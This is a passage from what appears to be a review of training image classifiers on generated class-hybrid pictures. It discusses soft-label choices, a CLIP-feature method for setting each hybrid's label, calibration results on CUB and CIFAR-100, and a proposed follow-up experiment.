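of the label and the original class the rest. With $s=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$, the label is half and half, and accuracy on CUB rose by 0.25 percentage points over training without hybrids. With $\gamma=0.5$, which gives the target class 71% of the label, it rose by 0.92 points. The choice mattered more when the training set had only five photographs per class. There the half-and-half label lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, while giving the target 93% raised it by 6.2. The best label also varied with the strength of the edit, so one label for both mix factors is unlikely to suit both. These were all birds, though, which are easier to turn into one another than a rose is to turn into a motorcycle.

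Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, set the label for each hybrid separately. They generate a series of pictures that changes from one class to another, and note that the change is often abrupt. A nominal mixture of half and half may already show almost nothing but the second class. They therefore look at where the picture's CLIP features $E(x)$ fall on the line between the average features $P_A$ and $P_B$ of the two classes:

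$$\lambda_E=\frac{\big(E(x)-P_B\big)^\top\big(P_A-P_B\big)}{\|P_A-P_B\|^2}$$

The value is 1 at the average for class A and 0 at the average for class B. An S-shaped curve then converts this value into the label, and a value of 0.5 still gives a label that is half A and half B.

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, using the nominal mixture as the label left an average gap of 5.2 percentage points between the network's confidence and its accuracy. The corrected labels reduced the gap to 1.3 points, and accuracy stayed about the same (78.9% and 78.8%). In the same comparison, generated pictures of single classes with ordinary labels gave 79.2% accuracy, which supports the suspicion that extra images are enough for a small gain on clean photographs.

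Applied to the hybrids of Abreu and colleagues, the same measurement would also show how many of the 50,000 pictures contain recognisable features of both classes, and how many show only one, such as a couch whose label is half "butterfly". One could then train separate networks on the two kinds of picture with identical labels. If the semantic share under attack rose only in networks trained on the true blends, that would be good evidence for shared features.
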